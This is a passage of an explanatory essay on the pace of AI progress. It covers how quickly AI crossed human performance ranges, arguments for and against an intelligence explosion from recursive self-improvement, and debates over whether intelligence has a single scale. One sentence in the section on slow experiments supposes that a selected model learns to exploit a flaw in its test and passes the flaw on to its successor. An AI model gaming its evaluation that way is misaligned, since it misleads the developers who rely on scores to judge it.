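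1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>)

points a game. With *d* = 902, this comes to about 0.0055, or one draw in roughly 90 games and no wins.

The two ratings in that calculation are not quite on the same scale, because programs earn theirs by playing other programs and people earn theirs by playing other people. The true gap could therefore be much larger or smaller. But even if it were only 700 points, the champion could expect at most one draw in about 28 games.

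People now use computer evaluations to judge championship games. In the ninth game of the 2026 title match, the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, had a completely winning position according to computer analysis, but he then made several mistakes and had to settle for a draw (DT Next, *World Chess Championship*, 2026).

### Some faster crossings

Image recognition programs took only three years to cross the human range, but this range was much narrower than the one in chess. The test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a program scored if any of its five guesses about what a picture showed was right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates how well beginners do from the scores of five people, who were AI Impacts researchers and a few of their friends. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet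 got 84.7% in 2012, which was above the median but below the best of the five.

The top of the range was one person, the better of two who had practised on a few hundred images. This person got 5.1% wrong on a sample of 1,500 images, or about 77 mistakes. The program that AI Impacts counts as superhuman got 4.5% wrong in 2015, which would be about 67 mistakes on a sample of the same size. Luck could easily account for a difference of ten mistakes. Hardly anybody practises recognising ImageNet pictures, so nobody knows how well a real champion would do. If only two people had ever played chess seriously, programs would probably have beaten the better one long before 2006.

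In a more recent case, AI went from far below the average person's score to well above it in less than a year. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. In May 2025 OpenAI's model o3 solved 3.0% of them, while people solved 60% on average. By February 2026 a model had reached 84.6%. The best human solvers may still have been ahead, because the designers had kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved.

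Progress was similarly quick at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth 42 points in total. In 2024, DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal, but they spent up to three days on a problem, while students have four and a half hours for three problems. In July 2025, DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores of 35, enough for a gold medal, and said their models had kept to the students' time limit. The Olympiad's own markers graded DeepMind's answers. OpenAI chose the former medallists who graded its answers, so its score is a company claim. Five students got full marks that year, so neither model had surpassed the best contestants.

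It is unclear when these mathematical systems entered the human range. Most adults would score close to zero at the Olympiad, so a program could have passed the median person years earlier without anyone remarking on it. The advance from silver to gold took one year, but it covered only a small part of the range, near the top, so we can't infer from it how long the systems took to cross the whole range.

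### Tasks on which machines stayed behind

AI can take a long time to close even a small gap near expert level. Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes, from photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that automated systems started just below the level of an individual expert and took about ten years to reach it. On the American quiz show Jeopardy!, by contrast, AI seems to have gone from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best in two or three years.

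An AI system that reaches expert level in a study may not perform as well in a clinic. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven screening systems on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans. The best system caught about 86% of the cases it should have caught and the worst caught 51%. Most did no better than human graders.

Something similar happened with everyday pictures. Nearly a decade after programs passed the human score on ImageNet, AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reported that people were still better at recognising objects in real-world use. The test scores were misleading partly because nobody had measured how difficult the test images were. A program can match people on a test made up mostly of easy pictures and still do worse than people on the harder ones found outside it.

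Robots lagged furthest. In an old estimate that AI Impacts quotes, the roboticist Aaron Dollar thought that twenty years of work on grasping and handling objects had covered less than 1% of the distance to human ability. At a constant pace, the rest would take about two thousand years, though I doubt anyone would have used this as a forecast. The history of image recognition suggests that slow progress below the human range is a poor guide to progress within it. Image recognition programs spent at least 14 years below the level of untrained people, then crossed the human range in three years.

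### What the crossing times leave out

The tasks in the table are not a fair sample. Researchers can date a crossing only if somebody kept scores for beginners, experts and machines over many years, which is common in board games and rare elsewhere. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that some programs had only ever faced experts, so there was no way to compare them with beginners or average people.

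The table is also biased towards short crossings, because it includes a task only once machines have reached the top or come close to it. If machines take eighty years to master folding laundry, the task will be missing from any such table until those years are nearly over. Leaving out tasks such as arithmetic creates a bias in the other direction, because computers may have crossed the range so quickly that nobody recorded it. AI Impacts says it has not studied arithmetic closely enough to include it.

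Crossings may also be better measured by growth in computing than by years. At growth of 1.5 times a year, computing per dollar rose by a factor of about 400 million over the 49 years of the chess crossing. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, AI now gets a gain of that size in less than nine years. The comparison is rough, because it ignores the improvements that programmers made to chess programs over the same period. Still, faster growth could make recent crossings quicker than old ones even if the human range is just as wide, and crossings could slow down again if spending on computers levelled off.

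Yudkowsky has since said that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He added that it had so far taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That is longer than the weeks or months some people once expected, but much less time than the same transition took in chess.

Each of the older programs could do only one thing. Rybka could not play draughts, and its rating of 2902 points was no guide to how soon a machine would recognise a cat. Today's general models may cross the human range on many tasks within the same few years, because one improved model gets better at many tasks at once. Their abilities are so uneven, though, that they do not cross every range at the same time. AI Impacts expects that general intelligence might behave differently from skill at a single game, partly because practice may matter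 less. It also warns that past crossing times would be less informative if AI began to improve itself, since people improved the chess programs of 1957 to 2006 and the programs could not speed up that work.

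## Would human-level AI quickly make itself smarter?

Unlike a chess program, a human-level AI could work on improving itself, because AI research is one of the cognitive tasks people do. Better AI might then speed up the research that produces still better AI, and progress could accelerate even if nobody hired more researchers or bought more computers. Much of the argument that human-level AI would quickly make itself smarter depends on this possibility.

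### Good's argument and its missing step

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine was better than people at designing machines. He said the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

But a machine could be better than people at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) answers this objection. He argues that a machine designed by people cannot be more intelligent than the best machine people can design. If it is a better designer than people, it can exceed that limit and design a machine more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same.

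Good's reasoning applies only if the machine is better at designing AI than whoever designed it. Thousands of specialists design today's AI systems, so a machine slightly better than the best single engineer would still be a much worse designer than the company that made it. To outdo the company, it would have to run thousands of copies that worked well together.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers sets the argument out in three premises:

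1. There will be human-level AI before long, which he takes to mean within centuries.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "Soon" means within decades.
3. If there is an AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence, which he describes as at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

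Each premise assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a law, or the machines' own reluctance to create successors might stop them. Chalmers thinks that if something does stop them, it will probably be a lack of will.

For the first premise, he points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to do it much faster by thinking ahead. Whether the second premise holds depends on how human-level AI is built. A more exact copy of a human brain would be no cleverer than the brain, so a company that reached human level by copying brains might get stuck there. But programmers can improve almost any program and can usually extend a learning process. Today's neural networks have so far been easy to extend.

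The argument depends most on its third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can make one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and a hundred such steps would multiply intelligence by nearly 14,000. If it is false, the gains may shrink toward zero. In one of Chalmers's examples, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. However long that continued, the total gain in intelligence would never exceed about 21%.

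Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. He says that Turing helped to design the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. He calls the thesis the argument's most crucial assumption. When a journal published 26 responses to his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on it.

Whether the thesis is true also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure, there is almost certainly another, perhaps the logarithm of the first, on which it fails. Forecasters therefore have to specify which measure they expect to grow, even if they reject the objection that intelligence has no single scale.

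A separate argument concerns speed alone. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once the designers are machines, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because they now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The laws of physics would stop the doublings long before that point. The example also assumes that the work consists only of thinking, but somebody has to build each new generation of chips.

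### A simple model of acceleration

Economists have a growth model that makes the proportionality thesis more precise. Suppose that the percentage growth rate of AI ability, *A*, is proportional to

*E*<sup>*a*</sup> / *A*<sup>*b*</sup>

where *E* is research effort. The exponent *a* describes how much extra effort helps. If *a* is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because some of the new researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* describes how much harder research becomes as ability rises. If *b* is 0.4, then once ability has doubled, the same effort produces only about three-quarters of the earlier growth rate.

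When people do the research, effort grows only as fast as employers hire more of them, but when AI does it, effort rises with the AI's ability. Suppose for now that effort is proportional to ability. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*<sup>*a* − *b*</sup>, so growth accelerates only if *a* exceeds *b*. With the exponents above, *a* − *b* is 0.2, and each doubling of ability takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the exponents are swapped, *a* − *b* is −0.2, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last.

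These ratios look close to 1, but they soon lead to very different outcomes. If the first doubling takes a year:

| *a* − *b* | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | First twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times as long | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 0 | the same | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times as long | 3.5 years | 20 years | 101 years |

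In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. Nothing real can double infinitely often, so something the model leaves out would have to slow the growth. In the last row there is no intelligence explosion, because each doubling takes longer than the one before. Ability still grows about a thousandfold in 20 years, though, so machines could get well ahead of people fairly quickly in that case too.

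It would also be hard to tell early on which row applied. When *a* − *b* is 0.2, the first three doublings take 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months, and measurements of AI ability are probably too rough to distinguish that from steady growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a related model and reaches the same two conclusions: feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback.

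### Whether ideas become too hard to find

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks growth of the kind in the first row is very unlikely to last. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Thorstad argues that machines would have the same trouble, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

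His most relevant example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. He cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

In the growth model, this means that *b* is greater than zero, but not necessarily greater than *a*. Transistor numbers doubled about 21 times over those years, while the effort needed to keep the growth rate constant rose only 18-fold, so *b* is about a fifth of *a*. If research effort had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, chips would have improved faster and faster even though ideas were becoming harder to find. Evidence of diminishing returns therefore can't settle the question without an estimate of how much research effort rises as machines improve.

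Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Chess programs have gained roughly 50 Elo points a year, which is linear growth. But every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so their odds have improved by about a third every year, which is exponential growth. Neither scale measures how much more research a better machine would do.

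Thorstad's reply to the Turing example is stronger. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so his success tells us little about later rounds of improvement. Many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so greater intelligence need not bring greater design ability. Thorstad accepts that proportionality may have held at some moments, but not that it would hold through a long series of improvements. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population to reach infinity by 2026, but the growth slowed.

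Thorstad is arguing against an extreme version of the speed claim, though. He cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He accepts that diminishing returns may not be a great obstacle to research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. His objections are therefore strong against the claim that a machine would soon be as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice, but much weaker against the claim that one would go from the level of a typical person to well above the best human within a few years.

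### Where a tipping point might lie

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, questions why an intelligence explosion should start at the human level in particular. In an excerpt from his book *2062* published by Scroll.in, he accepts that machines might be able to improve themselves without limit once they reach some level of intelligence. He doubts that this level is below ours, because people could then simulate such a machine today and start the process. But it could be far above ours, and people might then never be clever enough to build such a machine.

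The first half of this reasoning is weak, since people can only simulate a machine they know how to design. Chalmers says that a system well below human level might in principle start the process if it happened to be good at improving itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also sets no fixed level at which feedback becomes self-amplifying. In its model, the threshold depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next, compared with how quickly research gets harder. A company might cross it with an AI model it already had by letting that model do more of the research.

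The AI researcher François Chollet and the writer Ted Chiang have raised a related objection, that no mind we know of has designed a better one. Walsh notes that the human brain has improved its own abilities only modestly, and that most of us still learn a second language as slowly as ever. This is a reason for caution, but people have never been able to copy a brain, change some of its connections and compare the two versions, as engineers routinely do with neural networks. The objection also counts just as much against the possibility of building human-level AI, since no mind has designed its equal either.

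Walsh also distinguishes doing a task from getting better at learning it. Deep Speech 2, a program from the Chinese company Baidu, learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people, but this did not help it learn anything faster, and only human researchers improved its learning method. That was a fair description of AI when Walsh wrote it, but it is less accurate for a system that writes and tests the code for training its successor, because that system's task includes improving how AI learns.

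### Slow experiments and uncertain scores

Even a brilliant AI researcher would have to wait for experiments to finish, and by Amdahl's law, the steps that AI can't speed up limit the pace of the research overall. Most AI experiments consist of training a model and testing it, which takes many chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. A million automated researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments, and would also need chips to run on.

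Better researchers might need fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues say that one attempt to measure how far researchers' work can replace computing, based on changes in the relative prices of the two, was inconclusive. More capable AI would also earn more money, which would buy more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback to be slower.

Progress may also come in spurts. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the best possible performance, AI can at most double its efficiency. A company might progress rapidly while its AI fixed everything that was easy to fix, then slow down because the AI could not help with the remaining work.

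Another difficulty is that a system can deliberately improve itself only if it or somebody else can tell whether the new version is better. Human experts have the same problem. In research Sotala reports on expertise in different professions, chess masters do well, and so do weather forecasters, partly because they find out quickly whether they were right. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers do badly, and in some fields with poor feedback, people with long experience are not much better than novices.

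Some improvements in AI research are easy to check, and others are not. Anyone can time a program, so an AI can try thousands of ways to make it faster and keep the best. Finding out whether a new design gives better legal advice is much harder. Somebody has to train the model, which is expensive, and then judge its answers, which is even harder once they are better than any human expert's. A company could test a hundred candidate models, choose the one with the highest score, and later find that it had learned to exploit a flaw in the test. If that model then helped to design the next one, the new model might have the same problem.

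Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. They therefore allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at AI research, and perhaps at much of mathematics and programming, but progress elsewhere stays slow. Chalmers raised this possibility in 2010, writing that an explosion in programming ability might bring no comparable gain in the ability to solve social problems or make peace. AI's abilities would then be even more uneven, and might fall well short of superintelligence.

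### How strong was the feedback in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues, who are mostly economists, tried to work out whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would accelerate even if companies stopped adding people and computers. They start from the growth model above, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, but do not assume that research effort rises in proportion to ability. In their version, progress is self-sustaining only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

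The first is the return to research, or how much algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, so they put the return at about 1. This is the borderline case in the simple model, where *a* equals *b*, and it favours acceleration much less than the figures for chips do.

The second number is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. The third is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many different tests. The third number is estimated at about 6.5 on that index, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points.

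The second number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from companies' reports that the actual figure has been about 9% since the arrival of coding agents, which are AIs that write, run and correct programs with little supervision. By that estimate, the feedback has been about 60% as strong as it needed to be.

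Feedback of that strength would still eventually make every advance by people two and a half times as large. A 1% improvement would lead to a further 0.6%, then another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. But progress would fade if people stopped contributing.

The conclusion is sensitive to the estimates behind it. Cunningham and colleagues list several for how quickly algorithms improve, and their formula gives a different threshold for each:

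| Yearly gain in the efficiency of algorithms | Productivity gain needed per point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% | no |
| 3 times (their choice) | 15% | no |
| 3.5 times | 13% | no |
| 10 times | 7% | yes |

If the highest estimate is right and research effort has only tripled each year, progress may already be self-sustaining. But effort may have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If effort has grown faster, each unit of research achieves less than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold again.

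In a note from METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists call these figures "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is from more capable AI to faster progress in algorithms. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks they considered, including data, chips and experiments, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The full paper adds that the 9% figure seems to have been rising. Their best guess is that AI progress was not self-sustaining in 2026, but this gives little assurance about the next few years.

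### What AI contributed to AI research

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its staff used early chatbots for short pieces of code, which they copied by hand. By 2025 and 2026, agents were writing and editing whole files.

It is much less clear how much this has sped up research. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported a figure of about 4 for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also counted about eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues think the upward trend is clear but find the sizes of these effects hard to interpret. People can misjudge their own productivity, and writing eight times as much code does not necessarily lead to eight times as many discoveries.

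AI models have had mixed results on tests with a clear score. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally do better than people on optimisation problems, even when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. METR studied an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that each further 1% took people about 16 hours, most of which they spent on ideas that did not work. METR then gave six AI models a version that was already highly optimised and up to $10,000 each for computing, and they made only small contributions. The contest has an exact score, so a lack of feedback does not explain this result.

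Agents may be good at finding improvements that people have overlooked, and there may have been few of those left to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and note that several researchers think AI has so far picked only low-hanging fruit. If so, a company that starts using agents could make several quick gains that would be a poor guide to later progress.

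Open-ended research has no exact score, and the evidence about it is harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite Si and colleagues (2025), who found that AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with human ones. High ratings do not show that the ideas would have improved anything, because an idea can seem good and still fail when somebody tries it. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found a range of weaknesses in AI, both in coming up with ideas worth pursuing (taste) and in carrying them out. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still unclear how to describe AI's weaknesses in research relative to people's.

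### How long experts expected the transition to take

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts how soon superintelligence might follow human-level AI. They surveyed about 550 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. Respondents imagined that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then gave the probability that a machine would greatly surpass every person in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30 years.

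| Group | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on general AI | 15% | 90% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 5% | 50% |
| All respondents | 10% | 75% |

Few respondents expected a sudden jump, but most thought superintelligence would probably follow within a generation. The most cited researchers were the least confident, with a median estimate of a 50% chance even over 30 years, but only 29 of them replied. People who attend conferences on general AI made up a large share of respondents. They may have been more optimistic because they had chosen to work on it, which probably raised the overall figure.

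The survey also predates the language models and coding agents behind the 2026 evidence, so the experts who answered it had no real experience of AI doing AI research. Its standard for superintelligence is closer to Good's than to the one used by Genewein and colleagues, because the machine only has to beat individuals. The experts might well have expected a longer wait if they had been asked when a machine would outdo tens of thousands of specialists working together.

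## Can machines and people be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

In the model of accelerating research, AI ability is one quantity, *A*, that can double repeatedly. Forecasts of superintelligence usually treat intelligence the same way and put people on the same scale. If no such scale exists, it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to be twice as intelligent as a person, or perhaps even slightly more intelligent.

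### Kelly's objection

Kelly, the technology writer, concluded in 2017 that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He objects that Bostrom depicts intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a small animal at the low end, a genius further along and plenty of room beyond. He compares this with the old picture of evolution as a ladder with people at the top. Every species alive today has been evolving for equally long, so cockroaches are as highly evolved as we are, and Kelly thinks there is no ladder of intelligence either.

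He challenges anyone to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Nobody has a measurement that would rank them. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways.

Kelly expects the same of AI. Calculators already beat us at arithmetic and search engines at memory. He expects engineers to invent kinds of thinking that no animal has, just as they invented aeroplanes with propellers and fixed wings. He thinks such a machine will be different from us rather than smarter, though we will want to call it smarter because it solves problems that we could not. He also doubts that any one machine will do everything better than we do. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class beat us at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average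 person at every physical task.

The list of animals shows that we have no complete ranking, but adding a sponge, which has no neurons, would make it less persuasive, because some comparisons can be easy even if others have no answer. The comparison with industry is also weaker for software than for cranes and lathes, because one computer can run both a chess program and a translator, and an AI that can start other programs can use their abilities as well as its own. Kelly acknowledges that he could be wrong and that somebody might discover a universal measure.

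### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), makes a more careful version of the argument. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. To turn this into a single score, somebody has to sort tasks into types, decide how much each type counts and combine the results. They say one such procedure might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be another, about equally plausible, that gave a very different figure.

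A scale of intelligence based on tasks that people care about favours people. It leaves out things we cannot do, such as detecting electric fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and environments such as the deep sea, where nearly all our plans would fail. IQ tests do not solve this problem, because a high score may go with wider abilities in people but need not do so in machines. Language models can already score above the human average, but few people think this settles whether they have reached human level.

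Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence" and AI's "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns, and can make surprising errors even at tasks it is good at. Strangeness is a matter of degree. An octopus's mind is stranger to us than a dog's, and an AI's is stranger still, because an octopus, like us, is an animal that has to find food and a mate.

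The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for systems that are far above people at some tasks and far below at others. She puts chatbots in this category. They can do far more than a chess program and outdo us in several ways, but have struggled with things as basic as counting. Even if engineers fixed all these weaknesses, chatbots would still have to be "dumbed down" to pass for a normal person. Schneider warns that people who expect to see a machine just like us before superintelligence arrives may be caught off guard.

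Chilson and Schwitzgebel think savant systems are much more likely than a machine that beats us at virtually everything. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines work differently from us. This prediction does not follow from their point about weights. Differences in design are a good reason to expect machines to be weak at different things than we are, but they do not explain why a machine's weakest ability would have to stay below our level.

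Their point about weights does weaken the speed claim. If every scale for measuring intelligence is arbitrary, intelligence cannot be what grows exponentially.

### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid favouring people by counting every task that a computer could pose. They define an agent's intelligence as

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

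The symbols have these meanings:

- *π* is the agent, which may be a person or a machine.
- *μ* is an environment, which gives the agent observations and rewards. It might be a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in environment *μ*.
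- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means that one adds up the weighted rewards over all the environments, and *Υ*(*π*) is the total.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a polynomial also gives those four numbers and then 58. With these weights, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average.

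Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. It is harder to say how people would score. Legg and Hutter thought people would do well in very simple environments but might be mediocre elsewhere, since much of the brain is specialised for information from our senses.

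An essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, which sides with Kelly, claims that every person would score low because most possible problems are like finding two pixels of the same colour on a television screen. This overlooks how the problems are weighted. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with a complexity of 100 or less. This weighting is a different kind of fault, since a machine could get a high score by being good at very simple puzzles.

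No program can calculate *K* in general, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and suggest a practical test could use a sample of environments.

A more serious objection is that the weights depend on an arbitrary choice. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, strictly, on the "reference machine" that runs it. A chess program is very short in a language that has a built-in command for chess. Changing the reference machine changes an environment's complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But a difference of 20 bits makes a weight about a million times larger or smaller. Legg and Hutter admitted that the choice could change how agents rank, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference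 machine was simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of weights can affect an agent's score. In one example, an environment gives the maximum reward for ever to any agent whose first move is "left", and nothing to any other agent. The rules allow a choice of weights that gives this environment 99.9% of the total. Every agent that starts by going left then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, regardless of their other abilities. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings its score as close to the top as one likes. Under another choice, the agent that is best in theory scores near the bottom.

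Leike and Hutter call the reference machines in their proofs unnatural, and hardly anyone would accept a measure that ranks doing nothing as the most intelligent behavior. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. One could require that the machine be easy to translate into a standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The formula defines intelligence precisely, but it does not answer Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because the weights still depend on which reference machine somebody chooses.

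Legg and Hutter both co-wrote Google DeepMind's report on superintelligence, which does not use their measure literally. Genewein and colleagues say one could limit the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". That would bring back the preference for human concerns that the formula was supposed to remove. This is a minor problem here, because the prediction that machines will far surpass people is mostly about tasks that matter to people.

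### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

Kelly also denied that human intelligence is general. He called it a very specific type of intelligence that evolved to keep our species alive on this planet. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for years, said in a December 2025 interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people are highly specialised and seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to grasp.

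Demis Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was plainly wrong and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that people invented chess and built airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

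LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, since he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He agreed that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said that this would be horribly inefficient for most problems. He also pointed out that the optic nerve has about a million fibres, and that a brain could implement only a tiny fraction of the possible rules for sorting their signals into two classes. Even ten fibres, each either on or off, can form 1,024 patterns, which can be sorted into two classes in 2<sup>1024</sup> ways, a number with 309 digits.

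Nearly all of those rules are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn. LeCun's calculation shows that the brain is not universal, but Hassabis had not claimed that it was. Hassabis's argument has a gap too, because being able to learn something is little use if it takes a million years. Neither position supports the idea that machines must stop at the human level. If LeCun is right that we are specialists, we may be bad at some useful tasks because evolution never prepared us for them.

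### Why AI test scores rise together

Even if a single scale does not follow from logic, test results might still reveal one. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists call this factor *g*, but they disagree about whether it is a real mental capacity or only a convenient summary.

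AI models show the same pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared how different benchmarks (standard tests) rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means two tests rank the models identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was nearly as high for tests in different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for tests in the same category (0.79).

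This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score that Cunningham and colleagues used to judge whether AI progress was sustaining itself. Epoch AI builds the index from 41 benchmarks. Many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, so Epoch can estimate how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. A model gets a higher index if it does better on harder benchmarks. Epoch can therefore compare two models that have no benchmarks in common, which helps because old benchmarks become too easy for new models.

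Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* statistically analyzes the data behind the index and finds that one common factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. A second factor is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on this second factor are good at long computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

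The same article gives two possible explanations for the large common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies improve them at the same time because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in either world. The article treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. In that world, an AI that got better at AI research would not automatically get better at medicine, and somebody would have to pay to improve each ability separately.

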